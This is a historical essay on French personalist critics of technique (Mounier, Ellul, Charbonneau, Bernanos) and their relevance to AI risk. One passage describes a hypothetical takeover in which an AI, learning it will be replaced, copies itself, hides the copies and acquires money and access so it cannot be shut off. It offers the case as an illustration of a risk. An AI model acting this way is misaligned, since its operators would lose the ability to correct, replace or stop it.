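# French Christian and Personalist Critics of Technology and the Question of AI Risk

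## Who these critics were and what they meant by person and technique

From the 1930s on, several French writers, most of them Christian, argued that modern technology endangers human beings by making them resemble machines. They were thinking of the worker who moves at the pace of the assembly line, or the citizen who shouts a slogan because he heard it over a loudspeaker. They hardly considered that a machine might one day have aims of its own. The four most important are the novelist Georges Bernanos, the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, the jurist and sociologist Jacques Ellul, and Bernard Charbonneau, a teacher of history and geography. French campaigners against artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on their work, and Catholic teaching on AI shares some of their ideas, so their arguments about factories and propaganda have become relevant to what people should fear from AI.

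Mounier, Ellul and Charbonneau belonged to personalism, a French movement that judged societies by whether they let persons exist, and that rejected liberal individualism, fascism and communism on that ground. The movement arose quickly as conditions in France worsened. In *Le mouvement personnaliste français des années 1930 et sa postérité*, the political scientist Jean-Louis Loubet del Bayle (1998) contrasts the France of 1928, when the currency was recovering and Europe seemed to be at peace, with the France of 1934. By then the slump had arrived, Hitler held power in Germany, and riots in Paris on 6 February had nearly brought down the Republic. The movement's young intellectuals concluded that a whole civilization was failing and that a change of government would not fix it.

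### The person and the individual

Mounier (1936) gave the broadest definition of the movement in *Manifeste au service du personnalisme*. He called a doctrine or a civilization personalist if it affirms the primacy of the human person over material necessities and over the collective machinery that supports the person's development. He described a person as a spiritual being with a certain independence, who keeps that independence by holding to values freely adopted and lived out in responsible commitment, and who develops a singular vocation through creative acts. He called this description a designation and denied that it was a true definition.

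Mounier (1949), in *Le personnalisme*, argued that a person has no true definition because people can define only what they can set in front of them and look at, and a person is exactly what nobody can treat as an object. He gives the example of a neighbour, Bernard Chartier. An observer can study him as a civil servant, a Frenchman, and perhaps a Catholic or a socialist, but he is a particular man and not an example of a type. Mounier compares such descriptions to photographs, a thousand of which would not add up to a man who walks, thinks and wills.

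The opposite term is "individual", which Mounier used in an unusual and unflattering sense. In the *Manifeste*, the individual is the human being scattered among passing moods, impressions and roles, who also grabs at possessions and guards them. Mounier contrasted this dispersion and avarice with the mastery, choice and generosity of the person. He meant two inner movements in tension, present in everything anyone does, rather than two sorts of people or two parts of one mind. By 1949 he had grown warier of the contrast, because it risked cutting the person off from concrete ties, and he emphasised relations with others. He held that the "you" comes before the "I", or at least along with it, noting that a child discovers itself through other people's eyes at six to twelve months and that the first wave of deliberate self-centredness arrives only around the third year.

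Mounier called the world of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* the opposite of a personal one. Its armies of doctors and psychologists condition each inhabitant individually, using minutely detailed information, but they do so from outside and by authority, and no one has to answer for a free choice. His objection rules out reading personalism as a call for institutions to pay closer attention to individual differences.

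Two other claims in the *Manifeste* bear on later arguments about technology. The first is that no family, class, state or nation, nor even humanity as a whole, may use a person as a mere means. The second is that the most pernicious evil of capitalism lies in stifling in most people, through misery or petty-bourgeois ideals, the possibility of being persons and even the taste for it, rather than in killing them. This second claim may help explain why the tradition should care more about slow degradation than about catastrophe, but it is not a full explanation. Mounier was ranking the evils of one economic system, and on the same page he insisted that personal life normally needs a minimum of well-being and security, which the dead do not have.

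The concept of the person itself also poses a difficulty. Mounier held that some people are "blind to the person", as others are deaf to music, and that they are partly to blame for it. This makes disagreement look like a defect in whoever disagrees, and it leaves outsiders with few ways to check whether a given society or device really diminishes persons.

Jacob Rollison explains in *Ellul and Personalism* that by "person" Ellul meant the opposite of a member of a mass. In 1935 Ellul went to a Nazi rally in Germany out of curiosity, and what propaganda could do to a crowd frightened him badly. He thought that people in a community stay distinct from the group and take part deliberately, while people in a mass all react alike and take part without thinking for themselves. Mounier contrasted the person with selfish isolation and Ellul with fusion into a mass, but both feared that people would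 no longer answer for what they do.

### The personalist groups

Mounier devoted his life to the review *Esprit*, which first appeared in 1932. Most of its contributors were Christians, many of them Catholics, and it promoted a personalism centred on community. A second group, Ordre nouveau ("New Order"), grew out of discussions organised in Paris by Alexandre Marc, a Russian-born Jew who soon became a Catholic. It issued a manifesto in 1930 and ran its own review from 1933 to 1938. Its leading members included Robert Aron, Arnaud Dandieu and the Swiss Protestant Denis de Rougemont. The group was federalist and wanted to move power away from the central state.

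The third group was a small provincial circle in Bordeaux, run by Charbonneau and Ellul. It worked with both Paris reviews and went further than either in questioning industrial society. Charbonneau and Ellul took students and intellectuals camping in the Pyrenees and the Landes to talk about the crisis, because they thought people who wanted a different society should live a little of it. In 1935 the two friends drafted directives for a personalist manifesto, a year before Mounier published his. The historian Christian Roy, in *Ecological Personalism*, calls this circle the Bordeaux School and treats it as a regionalist and ecological third branch of the movement. He has also called it "Gascon personalism", after a nickname it got at an *Esprit* congress in 1936.

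Loubet del Bayle counts the currents differently, as *Esprit*, Ordre nouveau and the Jeune Droite ("Young Right"), a set of young writers, often Catholic, influenced by the royalist league Action française. Rollison notes that this royalist connection may set the Jeune Droite too far apart to belong with the others, at least after 1934. Roy's list is more useful for a history of ideas about technology, but it has a slant. In *Introducing Personalist Papers* he describes a long effort to bring Charbonneau out of Ellul's shadow, and by Roy's own account Charbonneau's 1937 manifesto on nature came out in a newsletter with a circulation of eighty. Only later readers saw the Bordeaux group as important.

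The alliance with *Esprit* lasted until 1937 or 1938. Ellul gave his reasons for the break in an article written after Mounier's death, and Rollison summarises them. Ellul thought that Mounier cared too much about thinking and publishing and too little about action, that he treated the provincials as juniors, and that the review was drifting to the left. The two men also disagreed about theology. Mounier's Catholicism made him hopeful about what human beings can do, whereas Ellul, as a Protestant, thought the person fragile and in need of God to be freed from the self. Their ideas of the person differed too much for them to work together.

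### Four writers and a loose label

Georges Bernanos (1888–1948) was a Catholic novelist best known for *The Diary of a Country Priest* (1936). He was a royalist who had marched with Action française in his youth and broke with its leader, Charles Maurras, in the early 1930s. In 1938 he published a furious attack on the killings by Franco's side in Spain, which he had watched from Majorca. He spent the Second World War in Brazil, where he supported the Free French and wrote *La France contre les robots*. He never joined a personalist group. On Loubet del Bayle's evidence, the closest he came was publishing a "Message to Young Frenchmen" in the first issue of *Réaction*, a review of the Jeune Droite.

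Emmanuel Mounier (1905–1950) came from Grenoble and trained as a philosopher. From 1932 until his death, his life centered largely on the journal *Esprit*. He was a Catholic who was moving leftward, and he was by far the most favorable to machines of the four. In *Le personnalisme*, he grants that the machine, left to itself, is a powerful force of depersonalization, but he attributes a purely negative attitude to technical progress to poor analysis. The encyclopedia article *French Perspectives* interprets his argument as aimed partly at Charbonneau and Ellul, although he does not name them.

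Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) took a doctorate in law, taught at Montpellier and Strasbourg before the war, and joined the Resistance. After the war he worked briefly in the administration of Bordeaux, which left him with few political hopes. He had grown up in a nonreligious environment and converted suddenly, at sixteen according to *Bernard Charbonneau and Christianity* (Rognon 2020) or at seventeen according to Rognon (2023). The experience frightened him because he expected faith to take away his freedom, and he tried to escape it by reading anti-Christian books, including Marx. His faith survived, but he continued to use Marx as a guide to how societies work. He wrote both sociology and Protestant theology for the rest of his life.

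Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996) was Ellul's friend for about sixty years and, Roy argues, his teacher in social thought. He passed the competitive examination that opens a French academic career, but chose a post at a small teachers' college so that he could live in the countryside. Charbonneau asked Ellul to write about technique and took the state as his own subject. Ellul described his book on technique as "their work as much as mine" when he inscribed the Charbonneaus' copy. From the 1970s Charbonneau was active in the French ecological movement, which he also criticised at length.

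Charbonneau had a Protestant father and a Catholic mother and spent six years in the Protestant Scouts, but in a late book he called himself a post-Christian unbeliever. Rognon reports that he described himself as agnostic and post-Christian, and that he recited the Lord's Prayer every day until he died. Other labels differ slightly, but none makes him a believer: Ingrand calls him a "post-Christian spiritualist" (2022) and an "agnostic spiritualist" in *Actualité de la communion spirituelle entre Bernard Charbonneau et Jacques Ellul* (2024), and Roy calls him a "reverent agnostic". He did hold a historical thesis about Christianity. He thought that freedom, if it had to be dated, began in the year 1 with a God who became a mortal man. He also thought that Christianity had prepared the way for industry to devastate nature by stripping it of its sacredness, and he saw in the religion both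 that poison and its antidote. Rognon considers whether his last writings lean towards Christ and concludes that he did not make a leap of faith.

The label "Christian personalist" fits Mounier and, for the 1930s, Ellul. Bernanos was a Christian outside the personalist movement, while Charbonneau belonged to the movement but did not share the faith. A reader can therefore accept much of the criticism without being Christian. Mounier wrote that Christian and agnostic personalisms differ down to their inner structure but still agree on some basic claims and some practical conduct. A Christian grounds the absolute value of the person in the belief that God made human beings in his image. Someone else may simply decide to affirm that value, which Mounier thought no more irrational than any other starting point in ethics.

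### Technique, machine and *machinisme*

English readers know these authors as critics of "technology", a word that obscures the difference between devices and what Ellul called technique. His main book on the subject, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*, a title that suggests a book about devices. Ellul used "technique" to mean all methods chosen for their efficiency, in any field. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter introducing his thought, describes technique as a rational method for reaching an organisation's goals as efficiently as the existing technology and social organisation permit. The machine is its purest model, since it consists only of parts arranged for a result. But a filing system, an advertising campaign and the staging of a Nazi rally are also examples of technique.

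*Machinisme* is an older French word for a society organised around machines. In a textile town, the power loom is a machine, and the town is a case of *machinisme* if its working hours, housing and schooling are all organised around the looms. The study that breaks the weaver's movements into timed gestures is technique, and so are the personnel office's methods for selecting weavers, though neither needs a motor. Bernanos wrote mostly about machines and *machinisme*. Ellul thought machines had become less important than technique, and argued that technique develops by a logic of its own, which neither politics nor morals governs.

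The distinction affects what each critic sees as the problem with AI. A critic of machines asks what an AI system can do, while a critic of technique already sees a problem when an office reorganises itself so that the system can run it, even if the system's abilities are modest.

### Two places to look for the danger of AI

People who think AI is dangerous disagree about what the main dangers are. On the present-harm framing, they are effects already under way, such as surveillance, degraded work and dependence. An example is a warehouse where software sets each worker's pace, times the breaks and picks out the slowest for dismissal. The complaint is about what the software does when it works as the owner intended, not about anyone losing control of it.

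A takeover scenario is a future in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and humans lose control of them, possibly with fatal results. For example, a company might give an AI system a long-term objective and wide access to its computers. The system works out that its operators mean to replace it, which would leave the objective unmet. It copies itself to machines elsewhere, hides the copies, and acquires money and access until no one can switch it off. Better intentions on the owner's part would remove most of the harm in the warehouse, but they might change nothing here, because the company's intentions may already have been excellent.

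The vocabulary of the 1930s fits the warehouse almost without adjustment, because managers use persons as means and a method chosen for efficiency sets the rhythm of workers' bodies. It fits the second case badly, because these writers had a different kind of lost control in mind. Daniel Cérézuelle, in a short life of Charbonneau published with Roy's essay, describes the acceleration of industrial and scientific power, as Charbonneau saw it, as a process with "no pilot", whereas a takeover scenario has a pilot that is not human.

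Those who now speak for this tradition mostly focus on present harms, and some regard AI takeover as a distraction. They may be right. But a theory of the person can help explain what people could lose without settling what machines can do, and AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Do the tradition's own arguments against the mechanization of people give any reason to dismiss the fear of machines that act?

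## French attacks on American machine civilization around 1930

Books about the United States brought the idea that machines remake the people who live among them to a wide French public before the personalist groups had published much. Georges Duhamel, a doctor and novelist, published *Scènes de la vie future* ("Scenes of Future Life") in 1930. *Le Cancer américain*, by Robert Aron and Arnaud Dandieu of Ordre nouveau, followed in 1931. Much French comment on America was hostile. A McGill University master's thesis, *Les moeurs américaines jugées par les Français d'après guerre* (Weeks, 1931), gave about thirteen pages to favourable French judgments and about sixty-five to unfavourable ones, the last of them under the heading "the trial of Americanism".

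### Duhamel in Chicago

Duhamel, who had served as a doctor in the First World War, opened his book by asking what people mean by civilization. Droixhe (2022) traces his argument in *Gustave Charlier, Georges Duhamel, André Maurois, Jules Romains et l’Amérique (1920-1940)*. Before 1914, Duhamel had worked in hospitals and laboratories where a surgeon might draw on the discoveries of twenty peoples in one operation, and he had seen civilization as a single thing, both moral and scientific. The war led him to distinguish a moral civilization, which makes people more humane, from a mechanical one, which he called "Baconian" after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of experimental science.

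He thought that very little belonged to the moral kind if it included only works and ideas that could never harm human interests. Most inventions, he wrote, are like the poisons doctors use, which relieve suffering but cause it in wicked or clumsy hands. Taken alone, this is a mild theory of misuse.

In the travel chapters, Duhamel comes across a pit holding several hundred wrecked cars, a passage Droixhe quotes at length in *Musiques noires*. Duhamel says Americans wear out many cars so that they can sell and make many. In his view, they don't produce in order to enjoy things in moderation, but enjoy things feverishly, as if discharging an obligation, so that they can produce a little more. He objects to an arrangement in which people owe their consumption to the factory, rather than to how anyone uses a car. He criticizes skyscrapers in the same way, describing a Chicago building with twenty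 lift shafts and as many inhabitants as a small French administrative town, which the men who put it up will soon knock down to build something bigger.

The slaughterhouses Duhamel saw at the Chicago stockyards fit this account better than he may have realised. Carcasses hung from an overhead rail and moved past a row of men, each repeating one cut all day. Bacot (1990), in *L'avenir de la viande*, a satirical story that quotes Duhamel on Chicago, notes that employers tried out the first forms of "rationalized" work on this slaughter. Henry Ford later said that the packers' overhead trolleys had suggested his moving assembly line. The slaughterhouse was therefore a forerunner of the car factory, whose products ended up in Duhamel's pit. In the lines Bacot quotes, though, Duhamel writes more about death and emptiness than about the organisation of labour, and he calls the lake beside the city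 an enormous piece of absence.

According to The Spectator (1931), the stockyards, luxury cinemas, flood of cars and lawlessness under Prohibition had led Duhamel to more or less declare America a lunatic asylum. The reviewer found the book very amusing but of little value to a serious observer because it lacked a sense of proportion, a fault close to the one Duhamel found in the Americans.

Other French-speaking visitors drew different conclusions from similar sights. The novelist Jules Romains found the crowd at Coney Island vulgar, but also cheerful, unaggressive and reassuring for the future of the species. Gustave Charlier, a Belgian literary historian, saw the same shaved necks and straw hats everywhere and took them as a sign of equality. Hyacinthe Dubreuil, a French workman, had better access than any of them, having spent fifteen months in American factories, mostly as a skilled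 machinist. He wrote a book on whether the American worker was a robot or a human being. Ingram (1930), in *Robots or Men?*, praised him for avoiding extremes and reported that the industrial organisation and the workers' housing had impressed him. Dubreuil's evidence shows that an observer can learn little from standardized goods and clothes about whether the people who use them have become standardized too. It does not refute Duhamel, since a well-housed worker may still live for production.

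### A country or a condition

*Anti-Americanism*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, says its title can mean either a general rejection of whatever is American or opposition to something called Americanism. The second need not have much to do with the United States, since a Frenchman can suffer from Americanism at home.

Duhamel used "America" to mean both a country and a condition that had reached that country early, and he shifted between the two meanings. His French title, *Scènes de la vie future*, refers to a time and not a place, though the 1931 English translation restored the place with the title *America the Menace*. He argued that America was not young in every respect, because in material civilization its people were older than the French and were already acting out scenes from the French future. He expected Europe to bear all the marks of this "devouring"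 civilization within twenty years.

Elsewhere Duhamel is plainly criticizing the country itself. In a passage quoted in the Revista de la Universidad de México, he blames even the landscape, whose lakes, rivers and plains are all too large to incline anyone towards harmony. That fault could hardly spread to Europe. His criticism on race is more serious. When an American tells him that segregation is an insoluble problem, he replies that American prosperity rests on the crime of slavery, and that there is something morally consoling, even beautiful, in the thought that no one can ever expiate it. This is a forceful attack on segregation, but it also suited French readers, who could forget that ships from Nantes and Bordeaux had carried slaves and that France had kept slavery in its colonies until 1848.

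Aron and Dandieu (1931) attacked an economic mechanism in *Le Cancer américain*, published in the second year of the slump. They argued that industry and banking ruled the whole of life and that rational procedures were displacing concrete ties and feelings. A car sold on instalments illustrates the mechanism. The bank lends against sales that have not happened, the factory expands to justify the loan, advertisers find the buyers, and the buyer pays with wages he has not yet earned. Everyone in the chain acts on a forecast, and no one has to ask whether people need the car. When enough of the forecasts are wrong, the chain breaks, as it did in 1929.

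The title *Le Cancer américain* fits Aron and Dandieu's argument, because a cancer grows out of the body's own cells and they held that Europe had produced what they attacked in America. In their view, the Americans had taken a debased European rationalism, descended from Descartes, and applied it on a gigantic scale. "America" therefore meant mostly a habit of mind, which Europe could not have got rid of by keeping Americans out.

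This argument is better than Duhamel's, but the cancer metaphor weakens it somewhat. Any economy more complicated than barter relies on credit and abstraction, and a farmer who borrows for seed is also acting on a figure about the future. Calling the whole arrangement a cancer does not show at what point calculation becomes harmful.

### What the personalists took and what they refused

Aron and Dandieu influenced the personalists directly by joining them. Loubet del Bayle reports that their arrival gave Ordre nouveau a second start, and that they brought independent research, which they published in three books in quick succession, including *Décadence de la nation française* and *La Révolution nécessaire*. Dandieu died in 1933, and a contemporary later said that he would have been the Bergson of their generation. Charbonneau and Ellul worked with Ordre nouveau from Bordeaux, so the ideas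 could also reach them.

Duhamel's influence is harder to establish. The young personalists used "Americanism" for a society organised on ever more materialist lines, in which, as one of them put it, man seems to be a machine for consuming and producing. Jean de Fabrègues of the Jeune Droite complained of taller buildings, faster cars and more brilliant shows, and concluded that things were leading men into slavery. This is almost a summary of Duhamel's *Scènes de la vie future*, but such complaints were common by 1930, so the similarity does not prove that Fabrègues drew on the book.

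Unlike Duhamel, the personalists treated Americanism as a condition that other countries could have too, and they found it in the Soviet Union. Jean-Pierre Maxence accused Marxism of inheriting capitalism's materialism and its cult of production. The personalists thought France was unhealthy as well. They called the existing order, including France's, an "established disorder", and Denis de Rougemont mocked a republic of old men with stiff collars, fat bellies and bowler hats. Thierry Maulnier called his 1932 book *La crise est dans l'homme* ("The Crisis Is in Man"), a title that leaves little room for blaming America.

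They therefore rejected the position of the cultivated traveller who comes home appalled. They wanted new institutions: federal government, a minimum wage and some security of employment. Ordre nouveau and *Esprit* even accepted a measure of economic planning, so they did not regard rational organisation as harmful in itself. In his later defence of machines, Mounier answered Duhamel directly.

The United States soon stopped matching the label "Americanism." Charlier went back in 1938 and found Congress passing a law on minimum wages and maximum hours, while the federal government paid some 3,500 writers and more than 5,000 artists to work through the Depression. He wrote that a visitor from the Old World felt somewhat humiliated. France had no general minimum wage until 1950. A personalist could fairly reply that "Americanism" had never meant the American government, but that leaves little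 reason to keep the name.

### From Chicago to Silicon Valley

French critics of Silicon Valley often sound like these books. They describe a mechanism from across the Atlantic that has no sense of limits and is taking over the Old World. Duhamel wrote that American industrial civilization was "conquering" Europe, and today's critics call it "colonization". *US go home*, an article on French hostility to America, finds that the anti-modern right and part of the radical left still share this hostility, since both think the American model embodies materialism, capitalism and a uniform world.

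If critics of Silicon Valley sound like Duhamel, that is only weak evidence that he influenced them. Stronger evidence would be something like the evidence for his influence on the Belgian cartoonist Hergé: the official Tintin site's page on *Tintin in America* names Duhamel's book as a particular influence on the background to the story. There is no equally clear link between Duhamel and the critics of Silicon Valley. *Ludd contre les Américains*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that campaigns against new technologies, sounds like Duhamel, but it opens with Baudelaire, who in 1855 was already mocking the Frenchman so "americanized" that he took steam and gaslight for progress. If both sound like Baudelaire, the collective need not have taken its attack on America from Duhamel.

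The collective's argument is closer to that of Aron and Dandieu. It traces the dream of rule by engineers to *Looking Backward* (1888), Edward Bellamy's novel about a perfectly organised Boston in the year 2000. The book sold 200,000 copies in a year and inspired clubs across the United States, including 65 in California, which the collective calls "the America of America". Bellamy gave every citizen a credit card, and the collective sees in this the modern consumer tied to instalment payments. It also finds Bellamy's ideal in Soviet socialism, much as Maxence had found capitalism's ideal there. An indirect debt is possible, because today's campaigners read Ellul and Charbonneau, who had known Ordre nouveau, but it isn't needed to explain these parallels in reasoning.

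American influence in Duhamel's day differed from today's more than the shared vocabulary suggests. American methods then spread mainly by imitation. A French manufacturer who copied Ford's assembly line owned the result, and Ford could not switch it off. A French hospital that runs its records through an American company's platform now depends on a supplier that holds its data, answers to American law, and can raise the price, change the software or end the service. "Colonization" was a figure of speech for a change in tastes and habits, but it now refers partly to a power that one side has over the other. The closest counterpart around 1930 is credit. German banks and cities had come to depend on American loans and had no say when the lenders pulled back.

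Irénée Regnauld, a French essayist on digital technology, objects to the talk of colonization on different grounds. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, begins with the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked European regulation of digital technology. The day before, President Macron had announced 109 billion euros, most of it private money, for data centres in France. The two sides agreed on the aim of digitizing everything, although Regnauld says it would be easy to present the episode as a clash between America and Europe. Denouncing American colonization suggests that the problem comes from elsewhere.

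His examples are French decisions. Gabriel Attal, as prime minister, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times in a 2024 speech on bringing AI into the civil service. French police already use facial recognition, illegally. In Bordeaux, a Green city government was backing a huge data centre in January 2026. Regnauld does not deny the dependence, and he notes that the AI systems in such centres mostly come from the United States. (His wider quarrel with French critics of technology is partly about nostalgia.)

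The objection is strong against Duhamel when he writes about slavery or the size of the lakes. It is much weaker against Aron and Dandieu, who traced the disease to Europe and wrote a book on the decadence of France. For present-day critics, the question is whether they would still object if the supplier were French. Suppose a benefits office replaces its American software with a French product running on French servers, and its clerks still refuse claims because the score is too low. This would satisfy a critic who objected only to dependence on the United States, but one who still objects because the clerk no longer judges and the claimant has become a score is making the personalists' complaint, whether or not he has read them.

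## The 1935 Directives for a personalist manifesto

Charbonneau and Ellul made that complaint about France in 1935, when they had no American supplier to blame. Their "Directives for a Personalist Manifesto", written when both were in their early twenties, has 83 numbered points that run from the origins of their revolt to a sketch of a better society. Probably few people outside their circle saw the text before the journal *Cahiers Jacques Ellul* printed it in 2004. The publisher Seuil included it in a book ten years later. In *Nous sommes des révolutionnaires malgré nous*, a review of that book, Laberge (2015) points out that the "Directives" is the only one of the book's four essays that the friends wrote together.

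### Two students in Bordeaux

In *Bernard Charbonneau & Jacques Ellul*, Bernard-Maugiron dates the two men's friendship to an argument one night in the autumn of 1930. Ellul had recently become a strict Calvinist, Charbonneau disputed his reasons, and each hoped to convert the other. Ellul had been top of his class, while Charbonneau had needed three attempts to pass his school-leaving examination. But Charbonneau already had the idea that would occupy him all his life, that science and technique were changing the human species more radically than anything before them.

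Charbonneau and Ellul both had reasons at home to think society made little sense. Charbonneau's elder brother came back from the front in 1918 with a wound from Verdun. The family expected a hero, and the father asked to see the wound. The brother dropped his trousers, said "there it is", and refused to speak about the war. Ellul's father was out of work for long periods, partly because of the slump and partly because he was unbending. Ellul gave three or four hours of private lessons a day to pay for his studies, and he read Marx's *Capital* to find out why his father had no job.

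Bordeaux changed late and fast. It had little industry in the early 1920s, and nearby farms supplied its milk, meat and vegetables. When the slump hit the wine and timber trades after 1931, the city began a public works programme that brought new roads and coal-fired electricity, and it built a 47-metre concrete tower in honour of gas. Charbonneau remembered an older city centre where cats and dogs lived in the street in front of the main post office and machines kept to the pace of people and animals. Sébastien Morillon, in a chapter of the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour's *Bernard Charbonneau* (2012), traces Charbonneau's awakening to the cars that took over his street.

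### From everyday life to "social sin"

The Directives begin with experience rather than doctrine. Charbonneau and Ellul write that the need for revolution came before them and forced itself on them, and they call themselves "revolutionaries in spite of ourselves". Charbonneau liked to start from the concrete world and work up to general ideas, and he distrusted philosophers who went the other way.

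Charbonneau and Ellul saw concentration in daily life, in the form of bigger firms, bigger cities and a bigger state. They held that technique makes concentration possible, and they already used the word in the broad sense of Ellul's 1954 book. For example, a family that buys milk from a nearby farm can complain to the farmer if it is sour. A company that supplies a whole region needs timetables, contracts, accounts and a hygiene code, and once it has them it can supply a second region. Its customers have to complain to a clerk who has never seen the farm and who, like everyone else along the chain, followed the rules.

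This is how size produces anonymity, a point Charbonneau made in a 1936 lecture, "Progress against Man". He said the tragedy was that no criminal gang was behind it, only "a vast anonymous cowardice". Asked who was responsible for the tyranny of money, he answered: "None of us. All of us." The Directives call this "social sin", which means refusing to be a person aware of one's duties, strength and vocation, and accepting outside influences instead. They describe even the financial powers, which they say people should fight, as only the agents of economic forces.

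The idea explains how decent people can keep a harmful arrangement going, but it goes too far as a description of Bordeaux, where the chamber of commerce and the port authority launched the public works under Mayor Adrien Marquet. People who do not steer a process may also profit from it and block attempts to change it, and the phrase "all of us" does not distinguish them from the docker.

Charbonneau's 1936 lecture also complicates Roy's claim, quoted by Rollison, that the Bordeaux School was the first critical theory to challenge the assumption that technique is neutral. Charbonneau told his audience that machines "are neither good nor bad", and he counted regulations and the state among the machines. He blamed people's passive acceptance of technical progress, and he thought they could still take control of their civilization if they were not afraid to. Ellul later denied much more firmly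 that technique is neutral.

### Losing all measure

The Directives argue in their best-known sentence that people who resign themselves to no longer being the measure of their world lose all measure. The French word *mesure* means both a standard and moderation, and the sentence relies on both meanings. It would be false if it were only about standards, because modern societies measure constantly. Charbonneau complained that they justified everything in francs, tonnes and hectolitres. His point was that output figures don't show how much is enough.

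The Directives themselves use comfort as an example. They say that the capitalist state oppresses people less through financial powers than through a bourgeois ideal of security, comfort and insurance. Someone who heats a room to get warm stops once they are warm, but someone who wants to be as comfortable as possible has no such stopping point, since there is always a better stove. The claim holds up well here, and Charbonneau returned to it in 1937, when he wrote that beyond a certain level of comfort all the sources of joy dry up.

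Security is a harder case. An unemployment fund works by averages and tables and doesn't take any particular person as its measure, but Ellul's family would surely have been glad of one. Impersonal rules can also set limits. When France adopted the forty-hour week in 1936, a numerical limit in law protected workers whose employers had not chosen to protect them. "All measure" is therefore too strong, but the narrower point still holds that an aim stated purely as a quantity gives nobody a reason to stop.

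### One faith for three regimes

Charbonneau dismissed the conflicts between fascism, liberalism and communism as quarrels between "spectacular reformisms". In Roy's account of the argument, all three rested on a belief in measurable progress, and a real revolt had to start by rejecting that belief. Ellul traced fascism's origins in "Fascism, Son of Liberalism", which first circulated in the Bordeaux group's bulletin and appeared in *Esprit* in February 1937. He wrote that fascism also had a mother, technique. Liberal society had tried to absorb technique, then to stop it, and had failed at both, and fascism then took over with the violent means that liberals lacked. Roy (2023), in *Mass Movements, the Sacred, and Personhood in Ellul and Bataille*, finds this too sweeping, because a liberal government could also respond with a New Deal and put managers and experts in charge.

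A larger difficulty is that the belief that all modern regimes worship production evidently did not settle how much the differences between them mattered. Charbonneau said that the three regimes shared their final argument "despite the prisons and the massacres", a phrase that passes too quickly over those differences. In the summer of 1939 he followed the reasoning through and told friends at a mountain camp that he would not willingly take part in a war. He argued that defeating fascism would require a technical war, and that a society organised for technical war is a fascist society. By his own later account, he already knew about Nazi antisemitism. Ellul, who had signed the same Directives, joined the Resistance and hid Jewish families.

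### The ascetic city

The Directives close with a call for "an ascetic city so that man may live", in a passage quoted in Ingrand's *Bernard Charbonneau et Jacques Ellul*. Charbonneau and Ellul want a revolution against both poverty and wealth, so that everyone finds in a "voluntary city" what they need to live. This may be only a minimum, but it must be the same for all and balanced, "at once material and spiritual". They write that people are dying of an inflamed desire for material enjoyment, and some are dying because they lack that enjoyment.

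The "ascetic" proposal sets a minimum, both material and spiritual, as well as a maximum. A man with no work and no coal for the stove falls below the material minimum, and a well-paid man who has no time to think and nowhere to walk falls below the spiritual one. Roy suggests that the proposal may be one of the first Western appeals for deliberate limits on economic growth for the sake of the quality of life.

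The friends adopted Ordre nouveau's idea of a guaranteed basic income, which would turn technical progress to humane ends. This makes the ascetic city more practical than it sounds, but also more complicated. A guaranteed minimum needs registers, a budget and officials to decide who has received what, all of which are technique in the friends' own sense. They also wanted small local units, but a poor district cannot offer the same minimum as a rich one unless some larger body moves resources between them.

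The philosopher Pierre Charbonnier raised a more general objection in 2020, writing that we have no concept of autonomy truly independent of the mechanisms of abundance. Ingrand, annoyed by the remark, answers with the economist Serge Latouche's programme of degrowth, a society of voluntary frugality. Charbonnier has a point, because only a fairly productive society can guarantee everyone a minimum. But it doesn't follow that every further increase in production makes people freer, which is the belief Charbonneau and Ellul were attacking.

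### Clubs, camps and the break with *Esprit*

The friends' principles ruled out most of the usual ways of making a revolution. They wrote that they could not fight force with force, money with money or the mass with the mass. They would wear no badges, because people use badges to show commitment while doing nothing, and members had to embody the doctrine themselves. Ellul recalled that they did not want a party with a leader at the top, and that they kept acquiring unwanted faithful disciples.

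The personalists therefore worked through small groups, which bought a printing press in about 1934, circulated duplicated texts, and lectured around the south-west under titles such as "The Liberal Perversion" and "Revolution against Money and for the Control of Technique". The Bordeaux group had grown out of a press club whose members picked apart phrases that everyone repeats, an exercise they called the exegesis of commonplaces. Roy compares these clubs to a grassroots media detox. The exercise followed from their politics, since Charbonneau thought that the press, radio and cinema were spreading a "pre-fascist" mentality among people who held no fascist opinions.

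Charbonneau ran a three-day camp for the group in the Basque mountains at Christmas 1935, and others in the Pyrenees in 1938 and 1939. Students went boating with Ellul and hiking with Charbonneau, and held discussions around the fire.

Ellul and Charbonneau hoped that *Esprit* would spread this model across France as a federation of groups of about fifteen people, each acting locally. Ellul later summed up the plan as "think globally, act locally". At the review's second congress, in 1937, they failed to win the movement over, and they left rather than belong to what they regarded as a liberal debating club. Ellul's complaints about Mounier concerned Paris, politics and theology, while Charbonneau thought Mounier was too busy moving his Church from right to left. *Esprit* still published a long article by Charbonneau on schools that November. The friends then drew closer to Ordre nouveau,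 but its review soon closed, Ellul's teaching took him away from Bordeaux, and the war scattered the groups.

### The feeling for nature

Nature plays a small part in the argument of the Directives. Charbonneau made it central to "The Feeling for Nature, a Revolutionary Force", a 53-page essay he wrote between March and May 1937. He wanted this feeling to be for personalism what class consciousness was for socialism. Just as a socialist asks workers to see their low wages as a shared condition they can fight, Charbonneau asked townspeople to see their longing for woods and rivers as evidence of what their ordinary lives had deprived them of.

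Such longings were not confined to comfortable people like Charbonneau, who was a pharmacist's son. During his military service, he had just met a photoengraver from Nantes, an orthodox left-wing militant, who wanted a simple life close to nature. Charbonneau concluded in the essay that these instincts belong to human beings and not to a class, though one man is weak evidence for so general a claim.

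In the essay, Charbonneau wanted a society that kept nature and civilization in opposition, so that nobody became either an animal in nature or a cog in the social machine. He did not recommend going back to the wild. As Morillon quotes the essay, people who are too civilized disappear, while people without civilization are powerless. Charbonneau disliked treating nature as scenery. He thought the true friend of nature knows the river he has bathed in, and a trout angler must in some sense become a trout. He also attacked tourism, writing that people needed "a less artificial life" rather than a Sunday in the country. He proposed organising through local societies, such as Friends of the Landes or Friends of the Basque Mountains.

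### Was this an early political ecology?

Roy argues that the 1937 essay can be considered the founding document of political ecology as a revolutionary position beyond right and left. He also holds that the origins of the Green movement "must be traced" to this group, not to Germany or the United States.

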